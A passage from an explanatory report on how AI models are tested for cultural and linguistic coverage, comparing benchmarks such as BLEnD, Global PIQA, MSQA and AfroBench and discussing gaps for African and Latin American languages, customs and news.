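The programs also gave higher average scores to pictures of joggers and footballers in unsuitable clothes. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored ordinary clothing higher, while CLIP still scored traditional clothing slightly higher. The country's name therefore seems to have raised the scores for traditional clothing relative to ordinary clothing in two of the three programs. But the averages compare pictures of different countries, so other differences between the pictures could have contributed. Scoring two pictures of the same country that differ only in clothing would isolate the effect of clothing.

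Automatic scores can also miss a decline that local people notice. In another experiment, *Exposing Blindspots* had models edit a picture five times in a row to make it represent a particular country. CLIP's scores stayed level or rose slightly, but ratings from people native to the country fell sharply.

Text tests can have the same flaw. Suppose a test awards a point for each Norwegian symbol in a story. A tale with a fjord, a forest spirit and a heroine called Freya scores 3, while one about two siblings in Drammen arguing over their mother's flat scores 0. But Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and the second story may be much closer to what Norwegians write. Training a model to raise this score would add symbols to its stories without changing their plots.

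Researchers can avoid this by measuring how often people use the same symbol:

excess = share of model outputs with the symbol − share of human outputs with the symbol

If fjords appeared in 90 percent of a model's Norwegian stories and 15 percent of stories by Norwegians, the excess would be 75 percentage points. A large positive figure suggests a stereotype, and a large negative one suggests an omission. The human stories have to answer the same request as the model's, because a comparison with tourist brochures, which mention fjords often, could hide the model's overuse of them.

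*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) used 480 prompts covering 16 countries and ten everyday activities. It measured how closely a picture of "a person from" a country resembled a picture of a person from that country doing an activity such as hiking or cooking. If the two hardly differ, nationality may be overriding the activity. Australians appeared in suitable clothes for golf, tennis and hiking.

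Local people can also help decide what counts as a good picture. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from eight countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, helped write the criteria and judged 312 images. They compared three pictures for each prompt, because one picture can't show whether a model always draws a country the same way. The groups were too small to support firm statistical conclusions, and the process is slow to repeat for every new model.

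*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes an automatic scorer that checks whether a picture is culturally plausible for its prompt, without assuming that a culture has only one correct version. This scorer needs the same test as CLIP, using two pictures of joggers from the same country, one with the joggers in running clothes and the other with them in traditional robes.

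## Testing knowledge of everyday life across regions

Unlike stories, many questions about daily life have correct answers. Researchers can ask people in Morocco what children eat at school, then check whether a model gives the same answer. Tests like this measure omission, where a model lacks knowledge of a place.

### How local people build a test

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD, a 2024 test of everyday knowledge, from 16 regions to 33 combinations of language and region, and invited other researchers to compete on it.

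For the original test, local people wrote questions about food, sport, work, family, school and holidays. The organisers ruled out yes-or-no questions and questions that invite stereotypes, such as who does the housework. In each region, at least five native speakers answered in their own language, without AI or a search engine. Local researchers merged equivalent answers, such as "apple" and "apples", and discarded any that didn't address the question. Respondents could also mark a question as irrelevant, as a Bulgarian might if asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival.

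Researchers ask a model the questions in the local language and in English. A program marks a short answer as correct if it matches one that local people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most common local answer, and the wrong options come from other regions.

For the regions added in 2026, the researchers translated the original questions or changed the country named in them. Local people supplied the answers but not the questions, so the test can't show which questions they would have asked.

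The table shows one question of each common type. The festival question is an invented illustration:

| Type | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Food | What time do people in this region usually have dinner? | BLEnD |
| School | What is the most common snack for schoolchildren in Australia? | BLEnD |
| Festivals | What do people in China eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival? | Illustration |
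| Manners | A guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. Should the host open it now or later? | The scenarios of Arif and colleagues |
| Physical common sense | To lift an egg yolk with a squeezed water bottle, should you release the bottle or keep pressing? | PIQA, an English test |

Question format makes a large difference to scores. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 93 percent on multiple-choice questions for the new regions but 60 percent on short answers. For Morocco, it scored 85 percent on multiple choice and 43 percent on short answers in English. On a multiple-choice question about Morocco, a model that recognises the wrong options as Swedish or Japanese can rule them out without knowing much about Morocco.

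### The main tests compared

The best-known tests cover different kinds of knowledge. *CulturalBench* (2024) tests knowledge of customs, using questions that people wrote with help from AI. INCLUDE collects questions from local exams. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests common sense about everyday objects and activities, and has since added scores for 2026 models. *LocalBench* (2025) tests local knowledge below the national level, and describes WorldBench as a test of recall of national indicators such as GDP and literacy rates. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural facts that native speakers found in local sources.

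| Test | Coverage | Items | Who wrote them | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, extended | 33 combinations of language and region | 15,000 short-answer questions in the original | Local people | 59.5 percent for the best 2026 competition entry, on new regions |
| *CulturalBench* | 45 regions | 1,227 or 1,696, depending on the version | People working with AI | 28.7 to 61.5 percent for older models |
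| INCLUDE | 44 languages | About 197,000 | Local examiners | 90.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 |
| *Global PIQA* | 141 language varieties | About 100 local and 103 translated questions per language | More than 350 researchers | Over 90 percent for the best 2026 models |
| WorldBench | More than 180 countries | One per country and indicator | Researchers, from official statistics | Errors about 1.5 times as common for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, for models up to 2024 |
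| MSQA | 11 language groups | 1,064 | Native speakers | 68.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.6 for GPT-5.5 |

The INCLUDE score comes from a forum post that copies figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The score is an average, so it doesn't show which languages had the lowest scores. Chen and colleagues list INCLUDE as covering 197 regions, apparently because they misread its number of questions as its number of regions.

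The *CulturalBench* and WorldBench scores are now mainly of historical interest, and *Global PIQA*, MSQA and the new parts of BLEnD are better evidence about recent models. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports that people scored 92.4 percent on *CulturalBench*, far above any model of the time. Models then did best on questions about North America, northern Europe and South Asia, and models from Chinese and European companies had no advantage on questions about their own regions.

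Gemini's lead on MSQA is probably overstated. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, including its own. While building the test, the researchers also flagged questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao usually got right, and revised or replaced some of them. No Gemini model was used in that step, so the questions may be unusually hard for Gemini's competitors.

A test can also cover many countries unevenly. *CultureForest* (2026), which focuses on manners and customs, has 5,378 items from 53 countries and regions. New Zealand has 312 items, China has 74, and all of the Americas together have 380. A simple average over the items would give New Zealand about four times as much weight as China.

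### Two ways to calculate the gap

*Global PIQA* reports regional averages for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model it tested. On the translated questions, the model got 88.1 percent right in European languages and 60.5 percent in sub-Saharan African ones. Researchers can express the gap in two ways:

accuracy gap = 88.1 − 60.5 = 27.6 points

error ratio = (100 − 60.5) ÷ (100 − 88.1) = 39.5 ÷ 11.9 = 3.3

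If the next version made half as many errors in both groups of languages, the accuracy gap would shrink to 13.8 points, but speakers of African languages would still get 3.3 times as many wrong answers as speakers of European languages.

The two measures also diverge for real models. The table compares each model's best and worst languages on MSQA, with both gaps calculated from the published scores:

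| Model | Best language | Worst language | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | French, 58.5 | Japanese, 30.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Russian, 62.6 | Chinese, 38.3 | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | French, 66.5 | Chinese, 44.5 | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Portuguese, 58.6 | Japanese, 23.7 | 34.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | French, 79.7 | Japanese, 52.8 | 26.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Portuguese, 55.7 | Japanese, 21.8 | 33.9 | 1.8 |
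| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | English, 60.5 | Japanese, 34.9 | 25.6 | 1.6 |

The gap in points fell in all three families. The error ratio stayed about the same for GPT, rose for Gemini and fell for DeepSeek. These scores combine a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted. These models rarely decline to answer, so their scores are close to plain accuracy.

Small changes in the table mean little because most languages have only 80 to 95 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The Japanese questions are also harder than the Thai and Portuguese ones, and the two Gemini models differ in size as well as age.

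The gap in points better reflects what users experience because it is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions. The ratio shows whether both groups benefit from progress at the same rate, but it becomes unreliable when a model makes almost no errors in its best language. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every translated *Global PIQA* question right in English, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero.

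In percentage points, the gap between widely written languages is closing, but the error ratios show no consistent trend. Some small languages remain far behind. On the translated questions, GPT-5.4 scored 99 percent in Peruvian Spanish and 28 percent in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 99 percent in Finnish to 20 percent in Ekpeye. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25 percent. MSQA can't show whether small languages are catching up, because it has no questions in Ekpeye, or even in Swahili, Hindi or Arabic.

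### Language skill, local knowledge and values

A model may answer a question in Lingala incorrectly because it processes Lingala poorly or because it lacks information about Congolese life. *Global PIQA* helps separate these causes with two sets of questions. The first set has the same culturally neutral questions in 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. For the second, researchers wrote questions in their own languages, often about local foods, customs or objects.

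The best model score in Lingala was 92 percent on the translated questions and 72 percent on the local ones, and in Plateau Malagasy it was 95 and 76 percent. In both, the models seem to have the language skill but lack some of the local knowledge. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best score on translated questions was only 33 percent, so a low score on local questions could reflect poor language skill rather than missing local knowledge. The comparison is rough because the local questions have only two options, so guessing scores about 50 percent, and because they vary in difficulty. In Isoko, also spoken in Nigeria, the best score was higher on local questions (96 percent) than on translated ones (60 percent).

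Researchers can also ask the same local question in two languages. GPT-4.1's short-answer scores on the new BLEnD regions include these:

| Region and language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 percent | 67.4 percent |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 percent | 54.0 percent |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 percent | 58.2 percent |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 percent | 43.4 percent |
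| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 percent | 47.4 percent |

Of the 13 regions with scores in both languages, the model scored higher in the local language for eight and in English for five. The Irish result suggests that the model has learned a fair amount about Ireland but can't express it in Irish. Questions in French or Japanese may draw out more of what the model has learned than questions in English.

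Older models relied more on English. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on facts about nine countries. The models often did better in English than in a country's own main language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) made a similar comparison across 79 models and used a statistical model to separate language ability from local knowledge.

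Automatic scoring can distort these comparisons. One competing team had people check its system's Persian answers, and they scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did. The scorer had rejected correct answers because Persian words take many forms.

Local facts are also hard for models to learn. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the reasons. Each time a fact appears in the training text, it adjusts the model slightly, and adjustments from more common text can overwrite those from a rare fact. Post-training may then teach the model to avoid obscure questions, because it penalizes a wrong answer more than a cautious one. Even if the model has learned the fact, the usual way of choosing words can exclude a correct answer that the model gives a low probability.

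Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39 percent of MSQA's questions, which lowered its overall score to 49.0. When it did answer, it was right 64.5 percent of the time, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most other models rarely declined to answer, and when they reported more than 90 percent confidence, they were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time.

A model's knowledge of a culture is separate from the values its answers reflect. For example, a model could accurately describe how Moroccan families arrange a wedding and still advise every user to put personal choice first. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tests the two separately, using *CulturalBench* for knowledge and the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map for values. It also uses etiquette scenarios to test whether a model can apply cultural knowledge.

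### What laboratories publish

The February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's first to include multilingual tests. A system card is the safety and capability report that accompanies a model. According to Anthropic, this one covers the accuracy gap between English and several languages with little training data.

For its current models, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results in 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a translated exam. The figures show how each model did relative to its own result in English:

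| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 percent | 98.1 percent |
| Arabic | 99.6 percent | 96.6 percent |
| Hindi | 99.4 percent | 96.6 percent |
| Swahili | 99.2 percent | 94.0 percent |
| Yoruba | 98.5 percent | 87.0 percent |

The largest model has almost closed the gap on this test, but people who use the smaller, cheaper one still get considerably worse results in Yoruba than in English. Reporting each score as a percentage of the English score also makes differences in error rates look small. If Fable scored 95 percent in English, its Yoruba score would be 93.6 percent, which means 28 percent more errors. Anthropic's table doesn't include the English scores, so readers can't calculate the actual ratio of errors.

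A translated exam measures whether a model can apply its knowledge when working in Yoruba, but shows very little about what it knows of Yoruba life. To cover both, laboratories could publish results for each language on the translated exam and on a test that local people wrote.

### Trivia, translations and leaked answers

Many tests use facts that are easy to check but have little to do with how people live. Tanwar and colleagues' questions cover the years of wars, the birth dates of leaders, and the locations of national parks and monuments. Many Spaniards don't know when their past prime ministers were born, and a model that gives the correct dates might still misinterpret an argument within a Spanish family. WorldBench has the same limitation, although the facts it covers, such as a country's literacy rate, are useful in themselves.

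Questions about ordinary habits rely on general statements about what people in a country do, which *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* warns can turn into stereotypes. Many also have several correct answers, which makes them harder for models to answer. BLEnD's short-answer version accepts more than one answer, but its multiple-choice version keeps only each region's most popular answer, often based on responses from only five people. That format would hide the disagreements between Indian regions that Madhusudan and colleagues found.

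Translating a test can carry its American content into every language. Tanwar and colleagues note that MKQA, a set of 10,000 questions translated from English, includes questions about the American shows *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty* but none about Bollywood. Even neutral questions may not translate. The *Global PIQA* researchers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the test's language varieties use the same verb for both. They also removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye version because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west.

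Published questions can also leak into training data. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and two teams in the 2026 competition got perfect short-answer scores for mainland China. One of them, the overall winner, scored only 62 percent for Taiwan, where the answers were new. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained some of the underlying models on the older data, and therefore report mainly results for new regions.

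Many subjects also have no test at all in some regions, as Al Ghussin and colleagues' count of benchmarks showed.

### The 2026 language commitment

In September 2026, 60 signatories agreed to improve language data and the tests that use it. Their five-year goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026).

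The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation. UNICEF, the World Bank Group, Senegal's digital ministry and the British foreign ministry also signed, as did African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The full text, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, commits the signatories to work in four areas:

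- **Data:** build shared language data under open licences.
- **Benchmarks:** measure real progress towards the goal.
- **Tools:** turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use.
- **Safety:** protect privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

The text also calls for local ownership and for developers to use the new benchmarks. Voice matters because many people find speaking easier than typing, and because a literal translation can be dangerous. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) cites the foundation's example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model could translate as "thrown away water".

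Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's promises, but the coalition is still working out its governance. The joint text sets no budget or required score, and it doesn't define what it means to be able to use AI in a language. If the coalition relies on translated exams, it could meet its target with tools that produce fluent Lingala but can answer few questions about life in Kinshasa.

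## Coverage of Africa

Africa has about 1.6 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population, and roughly 2,000 languages, more than a quarter of the world's total. Studies of AI models usually cover a small part of these people and languages, so a single score for "Africa" means little unless readers know which countries and languages it includes.

The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers only eight African countries: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe in sub-Saharan Africa, and Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia in North Africa. An average over the four sub-Saharan countries gives Zimbabwe's 17 million people the same weight as Nigeria's 240 million and leaves out French-speaking West and Central Africa.

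### What Afrobarometer could add

Afrobarometer reaches far more of the continent. Its report *Africans want elections but don't trust commissions* (2026) draws on the survey's tenth round, which covered 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Interviewers spoke to people in person, in the language each respondent chose. The ninth round had 53,444 respondents in 39 countries, according to *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026). Afrobarometer's questions can test how accurately a model describes public opinion in countries such as Mali or Malawi, but they are mostly political, so they can't place a model on the cultural map.

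The main comparison so far is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined Afrobarometer with 19 other datasets. They described a group of people to each of 45 models and had it predict how the group's answers would divide among the options. The score compares the prediction with an even split:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to real answers ÷ distance from even split to real answers)

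The distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Suppose 60 percent of people trust their electoral commission a lot, 30 percent a little and 10 percent not at all, and a model predicts 50, 30 and 20 percent. The differences add up to 20 points, so the distance is 10. An even split would be 26.7 points away, which gives the model a score of about 63. (In practice, the researchers divide by an average over the whole dataset, because the formula fails when real answers are evenly split.)

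The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across all the datasets. Models did comparatively well on Afrobarometer and other opinion surveys, and worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices. But the prompts were in English and told the models whom to imitate, so the result doesn't show whether the models' default answers resemble African opinion. The main version of the test also pools all of a survey's respondents, so a model could predict the pooled answers well even if it couldn't distinguish Ghanaian from Ethiopian opinion. When Hu and colleagues asked about narrower groups in Afrobarometer and four other surveys, scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points).

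GeoPoll's *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast*, a smaller test in Kenya, compared AI-generated respondents with real ones. It reports few differences between the results of English and Swahili prompts, and warns of the limits of generated data in places like Kenya. GeoPoll sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that warning.

A more direct test would be to ask current models Afrobarometer's questions without naming a country, then measure how far their answers are from those of respondents in each of the 38 countries.

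### Tests in African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of language skill, and has since added newer models. It combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages and covers 15 tasks, such as translation, summarising news and detecting hate speech. Three of the datasets come from *IrokoBench* (2024). AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, AfriMMLU contains exam questions, and AfriMGSM contains primary-school maths problems.

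A shorter version of the test has seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. The gap was smallest for sorting texts by topic (83.0 against 89.2 in English) and largest for maths (57.3 against 88.8). Gemma 2 27B, the open model with the highest English average, dropped from 80.6 to 43.5, so it trailed GPT-4o by 4.5 points in English but by 22.5 in the African languages.

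Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, ran two of the *IrokoBench* tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores:

| Test | Model | English | African languages | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | GPT-4o | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 3.1 |
| AfriXNLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 76.3 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
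| AfriMMLU | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 63.1 | 24.9 | 3.1 |
| AfriMMLU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 83.5 | 10.5 | 2.8 |

On the exam questions, the gap in points more than halved, but Gemini still made nearly three times as many errors in African languages as in English. The two studies used different sets of languages and different prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

Most evidence on the newest models comes from developers and worldwide tests, such as the Anthropic results for Claude Fable 5.2 in Swahili and Yoruba described earlier. Specialist African tests tend to cover older models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) compares African languages using Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) cites GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but it is a plan for a test of Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola. Cost is one likely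 reason specialist tests lag. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two commercial models they tested.

### Knowledge of customs and norms

Most of these datasets measure language skill, and many are translations from English. For *Afri-MCQA*, native speakers living in 12 countries wrote about 7,500 questions in 15 languages and in English. Each question comes with a picture, often taken by the writer, and most questions are available as both text and recordings.

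Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 78 percent of questions correctly in English when given a picture, the name of the country and four possible answers. Without the options, it answered 38 percent correctly. The smaller open models answered 9 to 24 percent correctly without options, and close to none when the question was a recording in an African language.

Tonja and colleagues conclude that weak language understanding is the main problem, because switching from English to African languages lowered the models' scores more on the *IrokoBench* tests than on the cultural questions. This explanation fits the open models better than Gemini, whose score on the cultural questions fell only 2.4 points with the switch. Gemini still got 21 percent of those questions wrong in English, either because it lacked the cultural knowledge or because it misread the pictures.

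*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop between choosing an answer and producing one. Its 296 questions come from Igbo community sources in southern Nigeria and cover subjects such as burial, kinship and proverbs. One question asks what a family concludes when a kola nut, which hosts share with guests, breaks into five pieces. For 59 of the questions, the models also had to explain the answer in their own words, and an Igbo linguist scored the explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2 percent of the time, but only 26.0 percent of its explanations were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0 and 2.3 percent.

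As in BLEnD's multiple-choice version, some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong option recommended equal individual portions in the name of "absolute egalitarianism". The scores for the explanations are also uncertain, because they depend on one linguist's judgement. The linguist was supposed to rate accuracy and richness separately but gave both the same score for every answer. All eight models are well behind the best current models.

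The accuracy of most models' explanations was low in English, and switching to Igbo made little difference. Gemini's average accuracy score, however, rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. Testing only in English would have underestimated how accurate Gemini's explanations could be.

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) tests models on what people must or must not do, which can matter more than what they usually do, since breaking a taboo can cause serious offence. In one of its 65 questions about Yoruba norms, a young man is seated when an elder comes in without greeting him. The correct answer is that the young man must greet the elder first. One wrong option is that whoever enters should speak first, which reflects general common sense, and the other is an invented custom.

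GPT-5 answered 98.5 percent of the questions correctly in English (one mistake) and 89.2 percent in Yoruba (seven mistakes). In six of the seven Yoruba mistakes, it chose the invented custom. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 86 percent in English and 52 percent in Yoruba. Gali and colleagues call the Yoruba score barely above chance, but guessing among three options would score about 33 percent. The test is a pilot, and a few different answers could noticeably change GPT-5's score.

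AI judges are a poor substitute for local judges in this kind of work. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the Igbo explanations much higher marks for accuracy than the linguist did. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges rated stories about the Xichangana community of Mozambique 35 to 45 points higher, out of 100, than community members did.

### The range within Africa

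How well a model handles an African language depends heavily on how much text exists in it. Among the 14 languages in the short version of *AfroBench*, models did best in Swahili, which has more than 2.4 gigabytes of text in a large web collection. They did worst in Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, which has about 5 megabytes in the same collection, roughly the length of the Bible.

A language's number of speakers is an imperfect guide to how well a model handles it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* lists Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic among the languages in which Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well as in English. Kinyarwanda has about 18 million speakers, while Hausa, with 77 million, and Yoruba, with 46 million, are not on that list. Sorting by topic is also one of the easiest tasks, so a model that does it well in Amharic may still write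 or reason poorly in that language.

A chatbot for Amharic speakers can also cost several times as much to run as one for English speakers, even if its answers are just as good. Models process text in short chunks called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. According to *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised* (Chukura, 2026), a word that takes one or two tokens in English can take up to ten in Amharic, which has its own script.

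In languages such as Ekpeye, at the other end of the range, GPT-5.4 scored little better than guessing on *Global PIQA*. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) cites research on six models under a heading that describes 98 percent of African languages as "unsupported". The share of people affected is much smaller, because many of these languages have few speakers. The 15 languages in *Afri-MCQA* are less than 1 percent of Africa's languages, but they have 393 million speakers, equal to about a quarter of the continent's population. People who speak two of the 15 languages are counted twice in that total.

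AI models can leave out even widely spoken languages. Juba Arabic is the most common language in South Sudan, yet Chukura found that Claude could not translate a basic tenancy agreement into it. People use many African languages mainly in speech, but current tests are text-based and barely measure it. When Tonja and colleagues had open models transcribe recordings, most of the models made at least 85 errors per 100 words.

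### African English and French

Many Africans use AI in English or French. For them, having a model treat their usage as wrong is a bigger risk than being misunderstood. *Nigerian English* (Ugwuanyi and Aboh, 2025) describes Nigerian English as one of the fastest-growing varieties of English. The variety has its own conventions, such as saying that an official who is out of the office is "not on seat".

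Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a Nigerian and a standard English version with the same content (a matched-guise test). GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions less professional on a scale from 1 to 10, described local features as informalities or errors, and rewrote them to follow foreign norms. It also failed to recognise some culturally specific names.

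Four pairs of texts are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Translating Nigerian Slang* (2026) is newer but covers a different task, comparing translations by Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek with those by human translators. The human translations were better, especially at conveying context and culture, though the study describes the models as improving rapidly. Because slang is informal, the study doesn't show whether current models still mark down a Nigerian newsreader's English.

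*Nigerian journalism at the crossroads* (2025), an opinion piece in the Lagos newspaper Vanguard, warns that AI tools are pulling Nigerian newsrooms towards American English and could make the news sound foreign to readers. It includes no measurements of this effect. None of these studies covers African French, but the matched-guise method would work equally well for news from Abidjan or Kinshasa.

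### Oral history and colonial records

Models learn mostly from written text, and much African knowledge was never written down. Communities have passed on history, law and ritual by word of mouth, and many people learned to read and write in a colonial language rather than their own. A language can therefore have millions of speakers but very little published text. Foreign officials, missionaries and anthropologists wrote many of the older written accounts.

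Chukura, who is Shilluk, asked Claude for the history of the Shilluk, one of South Sudan's largest peoples. Claude replied with a few short, simplified paragraphs and added that knowledge of the early period comes largely from oral tradition and colonial-era anthropologists, and that both sources are biased. A historian might reasonably have given the same caution. The larger problem is that Claude offered so little history. This is one user's experience with an unspecified version of Claude.

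The written record on the Shilluk shows why colonial-era sources should be used with caution. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist Charles Seligman, working for the colonial government of Sudan, reported that the Shilluk killed their kings when they grew weak. James Frazer made this a leading example in *The Golden Bough*, his study of myth and religion. In 1948, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard pointed out that the evidence came only from tradition and argued that the ritual killings were probably a fiction. A model trained on both accounts could easily repeat Frazer's, because far more people have read and retold it. Adding more digitised books from the colonial period could make this more likely, while recordings of Shilluk elders and work by Shilluk historians would give the model other accounts to draw on.

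### African data projects

Several African-led projects are producing the missing material. Masakhane, a network of researchers across the continent, has built datasets for tasks such as classifying news and recognising names, and *AfroBench* now includes several of these datasets. Masakhane's African Languages Hub supports further open datasets. African Next Voices, a project funded by the Gates Foundation, has recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In October 2026, Barker reported that Togo had asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in the country's languages, but there is nothing yet to test.

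Small, carefully labelled datasets can greatly improve performance on a specific task. On Masakhane's test of recognising names in news text, a small model trained on labelled examples scored 84.6, while GPT-4o scored 40.7. Across all tasks with training data, specialised models beat the best general models by about 11.5 points on average.

Giving a general model more African text has had mixed results. In *AfroBench*, Llama 3 8B averaged 28.6. A version with further training on 100 languages averaged 30.0, but another, adapted to five African languages and English, scored only 19.3. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes a newer attempt to train several open models further on African languages. One of these models, AfriqueQwen 14B, answered 74.4 percent of Uzor and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly in Igbo, compared with 46.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which is five times its size.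 But fewer than 5 percent of its explanations were fully correct, about the same as for the larger model. The extra training may have helped it read Igbo without teaching it much about Igbo life.

The exam scores show that frontier models have improved in the larger African languages. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is due to African data projects, because the companies don't disclose whether they trained on the new datasets, and general progress would also have raised the scores.

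## Coverage of Latin America

Counting training text by language reveals many of the gaps in models' coverage of Africa, but it can hide the gaps for Latin America. Most of the region's roughly 660 million people speak Spanish or Portuguese, two of the most widely written languages on the web. Because many countries share these languages, a model can produce fluent Spanish even if its training text includes little about Bolivia.

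### Plenty of text, but from where?

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that Portuguese accounts for about 2 percent of the pages in a typical Common Crawl release. About 265 million people, or 3.2 percent of humanity, speak Portuguese, so its representation ratio (share of pages divided by share of population) is about 0.6. The ratio for Spanish is 0.65. Both languages are somewhat underrepresented, but each has roughly 20 times as many pages per speaker as Hindi.

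The same paper cites a much lower figure from the Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit, which put data from South America at under 0.2 percent on average. The audit traced public datasets to the organisations that made them, so Brazilian web pages compiled by a Californian company would count as US data. The figure shows that South American institutions build few of the datasets, but models may still be trained on a larger share of South American text.

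Most Portuguese text seems to come from outside Portugal, which has about a twentieth of Brazil's population. *ALBA* (2026), a test of European Portuguese, describes the Brazilian variety as much better resourced and notes that models tend to drift towards it even when the user writes in European Portuguese.

For Spanish, one source of figures by country is the Corpus del Español, a collection of about 2 million web pages. It has 182.7 million words from Argentina and 43.3 million from Bolivia, but Argentina has nearly four times as many people. The collection has between three and four words per inhabitant for each of Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Colombia. The corpus is meant to compare dialects, so a developer's training data may have quite different proportions.

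Separating text by country also reveals differences in subject matter. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured a topic distance of 0.035 between their two Spanish-speaking countries and 0.028 between their two Portuguese-speaking countries. Both distances are well above chance, but less than half the distance between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

### Remembering the news

*TiEBe*, the Timely Events Benchmark (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), tests how well models recall events since 2015. An AI model wrote the questions from articles cited as sources in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events in 22 countries. Nine models answered in English and in each country's main language. An AI judge marked the answers and agreed with a person on 88.5 percent of a sample.

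The models recalled US events much better than Brazilian ones. Twelve countries were at least 20 percentage points behind the United States in accuracy, or nine when counting only events before 2023, which all the models could have learned about. Accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy (a correlation of 0.73). Translation made little difference for most countries, and the largest drops were in Tok Pisin and Amharic. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be a bigger problem than language for Brazil and its neighbours.

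Wikipedia's lists are themselves uneven. The last column uses the countries' 2015 populations:

| Country | Questions in English | Questions per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 228 | 22.0 |
| United States | 3,228 | 10.1 |
| Mexico | 982 | 8.1 |
| Argentina | 135 | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 537 | 2.7 |
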